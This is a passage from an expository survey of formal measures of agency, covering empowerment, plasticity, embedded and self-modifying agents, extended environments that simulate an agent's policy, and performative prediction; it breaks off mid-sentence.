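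Empowerment also counts options that nobody wants. Suppose a courier can take the day's parcel to any room in the building. The courier's empowerment over the parcel's location is 3 bits in the original building and 7 bits once the saboteur has opened up another 120 rooms. If the builder encloses the chute so that nobody can divert a parcel, empowerment falls to zero. The saboteur's building therefore ranks first and the builder's last, although every parcel in the builder's building reaches the right room.

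*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) relates empowerment to a person's ability to achieve goals. Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals, each met by a different outcome. If the person always succeeds, an observer can tell from the outcome which goal they had, so the outcome carries log₂ N bits of information about the goal. This information can only have reached the outcome through the person's actions, so their empowerment must be at least log₂ N bits.

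Someone who can get a parcel to any of eight rooms on request must have at least 3 bits of empowerment. If requests succeed only 90% of the time, the minimum is 2.25 bits, by Fano's inequality. Someone with low empowerment therefore can't reliably achieve many different goals.

High empowerment doesn't prove that a person can get what they want. A panel of ten switches, each controlling a light that nobody needs, gives 10 bits of empowerment, so an assistant told to maximise someone's empowerment would choose the panel over the delivery service. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this gap can be as large as we like. Checking that the outcome reveals the goal isn't enough either. If someone rewires a lift so that every button leads to the wrong floor, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell which button a passenger pressed, but no passenger gets where they want to go.

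These examples are deliberately extreme, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated random one-step environments with neither fault. They compared empowerment, the information revealed about goals, and success in achieving those goals. The three scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### Agents that rebuild a block world

Salge and colleagues tested whether agents that seek empowerment would alter their surroundings. They used a simulated world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. An agent could move in four directions, pick up or place a block on any of six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. Before each turn, it tried every available action in an exact model of the world. From each resulting state, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted its different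 final positions. It then took the action with the highest count.

The researchers ran this program for 1,000 turns in three kinds of body:

- Agents that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. In a typical run, estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700.
- Flying agents had no use for earth, so they destroyed it, starting with the column in the middle.
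- Agents that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where they were, because they couldn't have got out of a hole.

For the agents that stayed put, empowerment still counted every hole they could have dug. They used at most the nine positions on the surface, but their empowerment also included positions below ground from which they could never have returned. Salge and colleagues mention a variant that counts only states from which the agent can return.

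In another world, a stream of lava divided the ground in two. Agents avoided the lava without any penalty for touching it, because a dead agent's actions have no effect and its empowerment is therefore zero. They typically picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. In a third world, lava spread every five turns. Agents built small islands, dug covered caves, or stopped the flow with dams and trenches, and none died in about 50 trials.

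Empowerment predictably rose, since the agents were choosing actions to raise it. More interestingly, they built bridges and staircases by choosing one action at a time, with no plan to build anything. But the worlds were small and deterministic, and the agents knew exactly how those worlds worked. The experiment also shows that a change can't be scored without specifying which agent it is for. The climbers' staircases gave them more empowerment than a flying agent would have had in the same place, while the flying agents' excavations gave them more than a climber would have had there.

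### Plasticity and the two-way loop

Empowerment measures only how much an agent's actions can influence its observations. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Ordinary mutual information can't separate the two directions. If an agent keeps repeating the last coin toss it saw, its actions are strongly correlated with its observations, even though it has no influence on the tosses.

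Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, does separate them. From actions to observations over n steps, it is

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the latest observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. A matching sum measures information in the other direction, from observations to later actions, and the two sums add up to the total mutual information between the action and observation sequences.

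Massey's version requires both sequences to start at step 1 and have the same length. Abel and colleagues generalise it to any two stretches of time, so that one can ask how actions in steps a to b affect observations in steps c to d:

I(A_a:b → O_c:d) = Σ I(A_a, …, A_min(b,i); Oᵢ | A₁, …, A_(a−1), O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from max(a, c) to d.

Empowerment is this quantity maximised over a chosen set of agents. Plasticity is the same quantity with actions and observations swapped, maximised over a chosen set of environments. For one agent in one environment, the agent's plasticity is therefore the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In a game of poker, Alice's influence on Bob's play is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

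Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment in a given environment, measured over the same n steps, add up to at most n × log₂ k bits, where k is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. The table gives examples with two possible actions and two possible observations over ten rounds, so the limit is 10 bits. The agent acts first in each round.

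| Agent | Environment | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | Copies the agent | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Copies the last observation | Tosses a coin | 0 bits | 9 bits |
| Tosses a coin for five rounds, then copies | Copies for five rounds, then tosses a coin | 5 bits | 4 bits |
| Tosses a coin once, then copies | Copies the agent | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The first two rows show the conflict. An agent that fully controls what it sees learns nothing new from it, and an agent that only reacts controls nothing. The third row shows that an agent can alternate between controlling and reacting. Abel and colleagues also estimated both quantities for a simple learning program choosing between two options with random payoffs, and their sum stayed within the limit.

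In the last row, each side responds perfectly to the other, but almost no information flows, because everything after the first toss is predictable. Abel and colleagues note that a deterministic environment gives every agent zero plasticity for this reason. By symmetry, an agent whose actions follow entirely from its observations has zero empowerment when we measure it alone. The carrier is such an agent if it sees where each parcel is and goes there. Its plasticity over ten days is then 30 bits, the same as Cao and Feito's sum, but its empowerment is zero, even though it moves every parcel.

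That zero doesn't measure the carrier's capacity, because the maximum is taken over only one agent. If we include every policy the carrier could have followed, its empowerment is positive again. The shared budget doesn't limit the sum of such maximums. For example, some agent can achieve 10 bits of empowerment in the table's first environment, and the copying agent could have 9 bits of plasticity in another environment, for a total of 19 bits. The theorem shows only that an agent can't fully exercise both abilities at the same time, not that an agent able to change a great deal must be poor at learning.

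Directed information also treats lasting changes differently from the delayed reading of the chute. If the builder picks the chute's destination at random on day 1, the parcel's location on day 20 still carries 3 bits about that choice. But anyone who has watched the deliveries since day 2 already knows the destination, so the directed information from the builder's choice to the deliveries is 3 bits on day 2 and zero on every later day.

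## How can an agent be scored when the environment runs and rewrites it?

Empowerment and plasticity, like universal intelligence, need a boundary between agent and environment that actions cross in one direction and observations in the other. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an agent that has such a boundary with one that doesn't. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, he can only press buttons, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy is trying to change the real world, and her brain is part of it.

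Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded. An embedded agent has no clearly defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of that environment. It is made of the same kinds of parts as its surroundings, so it can study and improve itself, and other things can damage it. AIXI resembles Alexei, because none of the environments it considers could contain it.

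*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent's score depends on how it computes as well as on what it does. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one prize easily, or it can crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very long computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If two programs both crack the box, one that computes efficiently earns 10 and one that overheats earns 0. Legg and Hutter's environments respond only to actions, so they cannot represent this game.

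### From limited programs to rewritable ones

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which takes computing limits into account. It is defined for a particular machine, which runs a program for a fixed time in each step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and takes a default action if the program hasn't selected one by then. The best program has the highest average utility over a set of environments when it runs on that machine. AIXI would never choose an action under these rules, because its calculation never finishes.

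Orseau and Ring build their measure of embedded intelligence in stages, beginning by merging this standard with Legg and Hutter's. They also let the program rewrite itself. In each step it outputs an action and the program that will run in the next step, within a limit on computing time and memory. To remember an observation, for example, it can output a successor that contains the observation. A program's value therefore depends on its choice of successors as well as its actions.

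In the next stage, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. This may be the proposal with a new observation added, a damaged version of it, or something else. A single law that deletes part of whatever is in memory can then represent a blow to the head that wipes out memories for every agent, whereas Legg and Hutter's framework would need a different environment for each one. The agent can also predict that its owners will give it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI cannot represent.

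An environment that can read an agent's code can also single that agent out. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment only has to compare the agent's code with a stored copy. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

How much this matters for an average score depends on the weights. An environment that singles out an incompressible program of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so Legg and Hutter's weighting would make it almost irrelevant. But an environment with a much shorter description could withhold rewards from a whole class of programs, such as all those longer than 500 bits, and the weighting would reduce its effect far less.

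### When the environment does the computing

At this stage, an outside computer with unlimited power still runs the agent's program. Orseau and Ring's final step is to let the environment run it. They suggest picturing the environment as a computer with several memory tapes, where the agent is nothing more than the content of one tape. The value of a history is then

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ.

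The terms have the following meanings:

- πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, including its program and memory.
- ρ is the environment law, which gives the probability of each possible next content after a given history.
- u is the utility of the history so far, between 0 and 1.
- γₜ is the weight of step t, and all the weights add up to 1.
- The V inside the brackets is the value of everything that comes after step t.

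The score of an initial program is V(π₁), its expected weighted total of utility over all later steps. The most intelligent initial program has the highest score among those up to a certain length. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long. The length limit applies only at the start, and there is no separate limit on computing time because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The formula no longer includes actions or observations. It can easily describe Soares's overheating agent, because the agent's thinking is now a process in the environment and can produce heat like any other.

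Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with the Game of Life. The agent is a square of cells on the grid, and the designer chooses their initial pattern. The cells outside the square can start in any state. One part of the agent's pattern is its "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The rules are deterministic, so the probabilities come from uncertainty about the cells outside the square.

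The best initial pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average. If the square is large enough, this pattern may have to detect gliders and respond to them in sophisticated ways. But it doesn't need to represent the goal of protecting its heart, because a thick wall would get the highest score if it worked best.

### Credit for shelter

The measure does give credit for lasting improvements. The table uses invented chances of survival to compare a heart that does nothing with one whose pattern also builds a wall. Building is risky in the first step but makes every later step safer. The scores give equal weight to each step after the start.

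| Initial pattern | Chance of surviving the first step | Chance of surviving each later step | Score over 3 steps | Score over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Heart with a wall-builder | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Heart alone, where a wall already exists | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Building the wall is worth the risk over ten steps but not over three. The heart in the last row does nothing and still gets the highest score, because V has no baseline. The lack of a baseline doesn't matter when we compare programs in the same world, where the wall-builder scores 0.18 higher than the heart alone over ten steps. But that difference measures what the builder added only because we chose the heart alone as the baseline.

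Whether the wall's other effects count depends on u. Orseau and Ring let u evaluate the whole environment from the second step onwards, so a designer could also give credit for other patterns that shelter behind the wall. The designer has to specify all of this from outside, and Soares explains why that is difficult. He imagines scoring agents by how much diamond they create, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To apply this score, we have to find the atoms in the description of the environment, which might be in terms of quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet. Finding the heart in the Game of Life is easy because the heart is defined in terms of the same cells that the law uses.

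The designer also has to supply ρ, which can be an accurate law of one world or a mixture of possible laws that reflects what the designer knows. Soares objects that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the environment, so the measure tells us little about how an agent inside a world should learn what that world is like. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the measure seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. These are fair criticisms of the measure as a theory of intelligence, but it still works as a scoring rule once someone has specified the world and the goal.

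### Who is being scored?

The formula scores the initial program, whatever happens to it later. If engineers replace a poor program with an excellent one at step 5, the poor program gets a high score because it started in a world with those engineers. We could instead calculate V from step 5 onwards, since the formula gives a value to any history, but that value would depend on both the quality of the new program and the condition of the world it inherited, including any walls.

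It may also be impossible to say where the agent is after the first step. The heart can drift away from its original square, and the agent's cells can mix with those around them. Orseau and Ring leave open whether the agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or something else, and what it would mean for such an agent to die. They also note that the only real choice lies with the processes that produce the initial program, such as its programmers, who are part of the environment too.

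Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, treats identity as a matter of degree. He replaces the designer's ρ with a prior that favours simple sequences of mind-states, and updates it on the agent's present mind-state, a. The utility of another mind-state, b, then has a weight of roughly 2^(−K(b|a)), where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a. A state whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. We no longer have to decide whether b is the same agent, but the weight depends on resemblance rather than influence, so a close copy that the agent never affected can count for more than a very different successor that it built.

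### Agents that predict themselves

A designer can calculate V for each initial program from outside the world, but an embedded agent has to compare its options from inside it. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how this comparison can fail. An agent that only wants money can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five, it assigns zero probability to taking the ten. Calculating its expected payoff from taking the ten then requires dividing by zero.

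An agent that relies on logical proofs can do worse. It may prove that taking the five earns $5 and taking the ten earns $0, and therefore take the five. The statement about the ten is then technically true, because the agent does not take the ten and in logic anything follows from a false assumption. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, implies that an agent of this kind will find such a proof if it searches for long enough.

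Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI, which they call joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions in the same way as its observations. It treats the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards as the output of one unknown program, and gives simpler programs higher probability. It gives every action a positive probability, so it never divides by zero.

Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence. For example, a courier running joint AIXI might have two equally likely hypotheses. Under one, the lift is broken and the courier takes the stairs 90% of the time. Under the other, the lift works and the courier takes the stairs 10% of the time. When the courier considers taking the stairs, its probability that the lift is broken rises from 50% to 90%. Ordinary AIXI would leave it at 50%, because its hypotheses don't predict its actions.

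Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the programs it considers, so it may have no hypothesis that correctly describes its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They prove a negative result for a very simple environment where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward copies the action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward does not converge to 1. Ordinary AIXI's method of learning about environments does not have this problem here.

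Some of the programs that joint AIXI considers stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter get their positive result by rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. They prove that the rescaled predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment that never ends, whatever the actions. In the copying environment, therefore, the missing probability went mainly to the sequence ending, not to the wrong reward.

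Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave in practice. It might never choose the actions that defeat it, and nobody has shown whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) address the underlying problem that joint AIXI falls outside its own set of hypotheses. They prove that an idealised predictor can consistently predict worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. An agent that relies on it can include the true world, with itself inside, among its hypotheses, and its predictions then converge to the truth. Earlier researchers solved a similar problem for AIXI by giving it and its environments a special oracle, an approach Wyeth and Hutter consider excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

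Meulemans and colleagues also measure how much an agent has in common with its environment. Roughly, they add the complexities of the policy and the environment, then subtract the complexity of the two together. If each takes 1,000 bits to describe alone but the two take 1,100 bits together, perhaps because the environment contains another copy of the agent, the similarity is about 900 bits. A preference for simple worlds assigns more probability to such overlaps, so what the agent learns about itself can improve its predictions about others.

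An agent can accurately predict the results of the actions it takes and still act badly. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs under which following that policy seems best. For example, an agent may believe that departing from its policy would be a sign that it lives in a world with low rewards, so it never departs from the policy and never tests the belief. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar trap, in which an agent believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore associates turning right with disaster and always turns left.

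The predictor is also incomputable, and Soares shows why just limiting its computation would not be enough. A predictor that includes only worlds needing at most t computing steps per turn needs more than t steps itself to run them all. Any world that contains it then needs more than t steps too, so it gives zero probability to the world it is in. Meulemans and colleagues also leave out cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, so their theory doesn't cover a rewritten agent.

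### Learning when the learner can change

*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) does cover modification of agents, but in much simpler worlds. In a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Miles adds a list of agents to this model, each consisting of a learning program, a set of sensors and a set of possible actions. In each step, each agent's program chooses an action and updates itself. The environment law then determines the next state and the next list of agents, and it can modify, create or delete agents.

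One of Miles's test worlds is a ten-by-ten grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches a goal, then returns to its starting point. Another cell contains whisky, which permanently makes the agent choose 90% of its moves at random. Miles tested Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. It failed to avoid the whisky because it estimates rewards as if the agent will choose the best actions from then on, which leaves out the random moves that the whisky causes.

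Miles then added coffee, which reduces random moves to 5%. Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and avoid the whisky, because neither drink affected its table. But when Miles added soap that erased the table, Q-learning failed again, because it lost whatever it had learned about the soap.

Miles's own method, called just-copy-it, tests a modification on a clone of the agent. When the agent finds a cell that would change it, it creates the clone, which uses ordinary Q-learning, and has the clone step onto the cell. It watches the clone for 1,000 steps and accepts the change only if the clone earned more reward per step than the agent had earned before. MacDermott proposed the same kind of experimental baseline for the tidying robot, but here the agent runs the experiment itself.

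The method usually worked. In a second world, an agent sorted files and could also run three programs. One gave it a faster way of sorting, one removed its ability to sort, and one erased its table. The just-copy-it agent kept the faster method and avoided the other two programs. A Q-learning agent that could run programs lost its ability to sort and stopped earning reward.

The method failed in one run on the grid because the clone drank the whisky and happened to do well, so the agent drank it too. Agents also consistently refused a camera that would have let them see further, because the extra detail made the table too large to learn within the test period. A longer test would help with both problems. Miles points out that the method would not avoid a modification that helps for a long time but does harm after a million steps. The method also needs sensors that show which cells will modify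 the agent, and a safe way to make clones.

Miles keeps more of the old boundary between agent and environment than Orseau and Ring do. Rewards reach the agent from outside the world through a channel that nothing can tamper with. The law can exchange sensors and learning programs, but these units have no physical parts. Scoring is therefore easy because the agent's total reward is always well defined, but the setup rules out an agent that damages its own reward channel.

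### Predictability as an achievement

Soares also asks whether an agent's prediction score should improve when the agent makes its environment easier to predict. If one parcel a day goes to one of eight rooms at random, a predictor unavoidably loses 3 bits a day, or 30 bits over ten days. If the predictor installs a chute on day 1, only that day's parcel is uncertain, and the total loss falls to about 3 bits. Soares leaves the question open. The answer depends on what the score is for, because installing the chute makes the predictor better informed about the parcels but no better at prediction.

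Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, propose a score that gives no credit for merely making things simple. Their agents live in environments like the Game of Life, which can run any program and in which the same local rule applies everywhere. Each agent is a finite part of such an environment, so there are always behaviours too complex for it to produce, however large it is. They define an agent's interactivity as

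K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both what the agent observes and what it does. An agent that repeats one action in an unchanging world scores close to zero, because its future is simple. One whose behaviour is pure noise also scores close to zero, because its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity.

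The definition of interactivity doesn't fully support their suggestion that it measures an agent's ability to keep adapting. A device that keeps repeating the same random string of 1,000 bits never adapts to anything, but it has an interactivity of about 1,000 bits over one repetition, because the string is complex and the past contains a copy of it.

The practical version avoids this problem. It compares the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor with those of the original, which keeps learning. The score is the reduction in error, so a device that has stopped learning scores zero.

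Lewandowski and colleagues tested this version on neural networks that could observe only their own actions. A deep network made only of linear layers maintained its score by producing actions that resembled a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Adding layers raised the score. A deep network with standard nonlinear units failed to produce any predictable pattern, and its score collapsed.

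The successful network had no outside world to act on, so its score measures continued learning rather than achievement. The builder who idles beside a working chute would score nothing, while a courier who kept rearranging the rooms in patterns it could only just learn might score very well.

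## What happens when the environment reacts to the agent's policy?

An environment that runs an agent's program can respond to what the program would do in situations that never arise. Few real environments can do that, but many respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant who has many credit cards. The applicant may respond to that action by trying another bank. If other people learn that the bank counts having many cards against applicants, they will cancel some of theirs before they apply. They are responding to the bank's policy, even though the bank has never taken any action towards them.

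In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment must treat two banks with identical records the same way. A policy-dependent environment takes the policy as input along with the record, so it can treat the banks differently if their policies differ.

The distinction depends partly on what counts as an action. If the bank publishes its scoring rule, we can treat the publication as an action and describe the environment with an ordinary law again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues note in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that one can recast any problem in which predictions influence outcomes as reinforcement learning. This is legitimate, but the score now belongs to whoever picks the rule, and the rule is only one of that agent's actions.

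### Environments that simulate the agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, define an extended environment as a function of the agent's policy and the history:

μ(π, x₁y₁ … xₙyₙ) = xₙ₊₁.

Each y is an action, and each x is an observation together with a reward. Because the environment has the policy π, it can compute what the agent would do after any history, including one that never happened. Ordinary agents can run in these environments unmodified.

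In one example, the agent passes through a series of rooms, and a random quarter of them contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent earns 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment simulates the agent in the same situation with a button there, and gives the real agent −1 if the simulated agent pushes the button and 1 if it doesn't.

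Pushing a button always gives the agent a reward of 1 and never causes a loss later, because the simulations take place whether or not it pushes. But an agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, while one that never pushes averages +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, five times each. Q-learning averaged −0.45, and DQN, A2C and PPO, which use neural networks, averaged −0.47, −0.50 and −0.24. An agent that tossed a coin at every button would have averaged zero. The algorithms did worse because they learned by trial and error to push, and nothing they tried in a room without a button changed their reward there.

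The self-reflection measure, Υ_ext, uses the same formula as universal intelligence, but sums over all computable extended environments in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1. An environment in this set must respond identically to any two programs that compute the same policy, so it can't penalise a program for overheating, as Orseau and Ring's environments can.

Two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still get different scores on this measure. Suppose one agent always takes action a. The other also takes a, but would take action b if it had already taken b once. Neither ever takes b in an ordinary environment, so their universal intelligence is equal. But an extended environment can simulate what each agent would do after taking b, and reward only the one that would return to a.

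Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to reflect on its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many such environments. That is plausible for average performance, but a good score in a single environment is weak evidence of self-reflection. In the button example, for instance, a machine that can't push anything scores 0.5 per room. The researchers accept that their examples are too simple to be good benchmarks and that unintelligent agents can do well in them by luck.

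A harder test used CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. At each step, the agent also made a second choice. In one version, it lost reward if that choice differed from the one it would have made if all its past rewards had been zero. In the other, it lost reward if the choice differed from that of a copy of itself with half the learning rate. The researchers tested DQN and PPO with and without a modification called a reality check. An agent with a reality check acts normally unless it sees a history containing an action it would never have taken, in which case it repeats its first action from then on. Over 10,000 episodes and ten repetitions, the reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both versions.

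The improvement is easiest to explain in the version with zeroed rewards. A learner that had never earned a reward would soon have acted differently from the real one, so the altered history contains actions the simulated agent would not have taken. The simulated agent therefore freezes, and from then on the environment rewards one fixed choice, which is easy to learn. The higher score comes from making the agent's hypothetical behaviour, and therefore the environment, simple, although Alexander and colleagues regard checking one's own history as inherently self-reflective. Whether the reality check raises Υ_ext overall depends on the reference machine, since some extended environments punish agents that freeze.

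Extended environments can also represent Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. The agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. If the environment makes the prediction by simulating the agent, the best policy is to take only the closed box.

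Alexander's *Extended subdomains* (2022) applies the idea to social intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had noted that an environment containing another intelligent agent needs a very long program, so measures like Υ give it almost no weight. If the environment can simulate the agent under test, a short program is enough. Alexander's example, which takes 10 or 20 lines of code, is a game of rock-paper-scissors against a clone of the agent that trains twice on every move. Alexander also proves that for any procedure that builds a different test for each agent, one extended test of about the same complexity can replace it.

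This gives every computable agent an opponent of roughly its own ability, but makes agents' scores harder to compare. A grandmaster and a beginner would both break even at chess against copies of themselves. Alexander argues that judging a Martian by how well it raises a human baby would be arbitrary, and that it is fairer to judge each species by how well it raises its own. This is a good argument that the task is fair, but it doesn't put the two species on a common scale.

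### Forecasts that change what they predict

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, even though a predictor's only task is to match the world. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative and give a mathematical framework for them. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) traces the study of these predictions back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928.

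In this framework, θ stands for the parameters of a predictive model, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on D(θ), the data it has itself influenced. Two kinds of model are of interest:

- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models.
- A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces. Someone who retrained it on those data would get the same model back.

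Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability q that some event will happen, and this makes the event's real probability 0.2 + 0.6q. The loss is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who starts at 0 will see the event happen 20% of the time and change the forecast to 0.2. The event then happens 32% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.32, then 0.392, and so on. The forecasts approach 0.5, the only forecast that equals the probability it produces.

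Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1. In the example, ε is 0.6 and γ and β are both 2, so the model's distance from 0.5 shrinks by 40% each round.

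When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an event that happens if the forecast is below 0.5 and doesn't happen otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

A stable forecast doesn't guarantee a good score. The next table splits the expected squared error in the first example into two parts. The first, p(1 − p), is the error that would remain even if the forecaster stated the true probability, p. The second, (p − q)², is the penalty for stating a different probability, q.

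| Forecast | Real probability | Unavoidable error | Penalty for wrong probability | Total error | Entropy of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.93 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.72 bits |

The total is 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q², which is highest at q = 0.5. Retraining converges to this forecast, which has the worst score even though it is the only one that matches the true probability. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both wrong by 0.2, but they make the event more predictable, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. The forecaster gets this better score by lowering the event's entropy, which doesn't require knowing anything about how the event will turn out.

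Measuring the loss in bits of surprise at the outcome instead reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. A forecast of 0 then has an infinite loss if the event happens, but a forecast of 0.17 has an average loss of 0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. This bound is useful when predictions have little influence, but in the example it is 0.6, a weak limit on the distance between two forecasts that must both lie between 0 and 1. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, therefore minimise performative risk directly. They identify conditions under which this risk is convex, so that standard methods can find its minimum, but in the example it is concave.

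Real responses are often abrupt, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover abrupt responses. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off. The paper proves that a predictor can still be stable if it picks at random from several models. Many learning methods are "no-regret", meaning that over time their average loss becomes no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among all the models such a method has produced is approximately stable, however people respond. The proof works because regret is calculated by comparing models on the data that actually arrived, regardless of what caused that data.

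In the example with no stable forecast, a forecaster can choose at random between 0.49 and 0.5. The event then happens half the time, and the average error is 0.255, whereas the best single forecast for those outcomes would have had an error of 0.25. Farina and Perdomo's other paper reduces the number of models that someone has to try on the public, which matters to a platform that can release only a few dozen a year. The number of releases needed is now roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters could still need more than a million releases.

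In Perdomo and colleagues' original framework, the response to a model depends only on the model currently released. The same forecast therefore has the same effect whenever it is published, and withdrawing it undoes its influence. The framework can't represent a lasting change, such as a bank closing for good because a forecast said it would fail. Farina and Perdomo extend the stability result to responses that depend on every model released so far. But a forecaster still counts as stable if its forecast closes a bank and it then correctly predicts that the bank will stay closed.

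### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much influence a firm has over the people who use its service. Let z(u) be the data of person u under the present algorithm, and z_f(u) the same person's data if the firm took action f, usually by deploying a different algorithm. The firm's performative power is

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over people of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

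where dist is a chosen measure of distance. For a video platform, it could be the change in how long each person spends watching a certain kind of video.

To measure a firm's power in an experiment, an investigator must vary the algorithm and compare what people do with what they would have done under the present one. The investigator doesn't need to know what the firm wants or how its market works. The effect of any single change is a lower limit on the firm's power, because the definition takes the largest effect over all possible changes. Hardt and colleagues also propose using existing studies of what happens when a platform swaps the first two items on a page, which assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what others do. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that investigators can use the measure to judge what a platform could do or to quantify the effect of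 something it has done.

The forecaster who now publishes 0.5 can change the event's probability by up to 0.3 by publishing 0 or 1 instead, so its performative power is at least 0.3. It could be higher if a new forecast causes the event in some cases and prevents it in others, because these effects partly cancel out in the overall frequency. An investigator can't determine the exact figure from the frequencies alone, because no case can be observed under both forecasts.

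Hardt and colleagues also split performative risk into a part due to learning and a part due to steering. If R(φ, θ) is the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces, then

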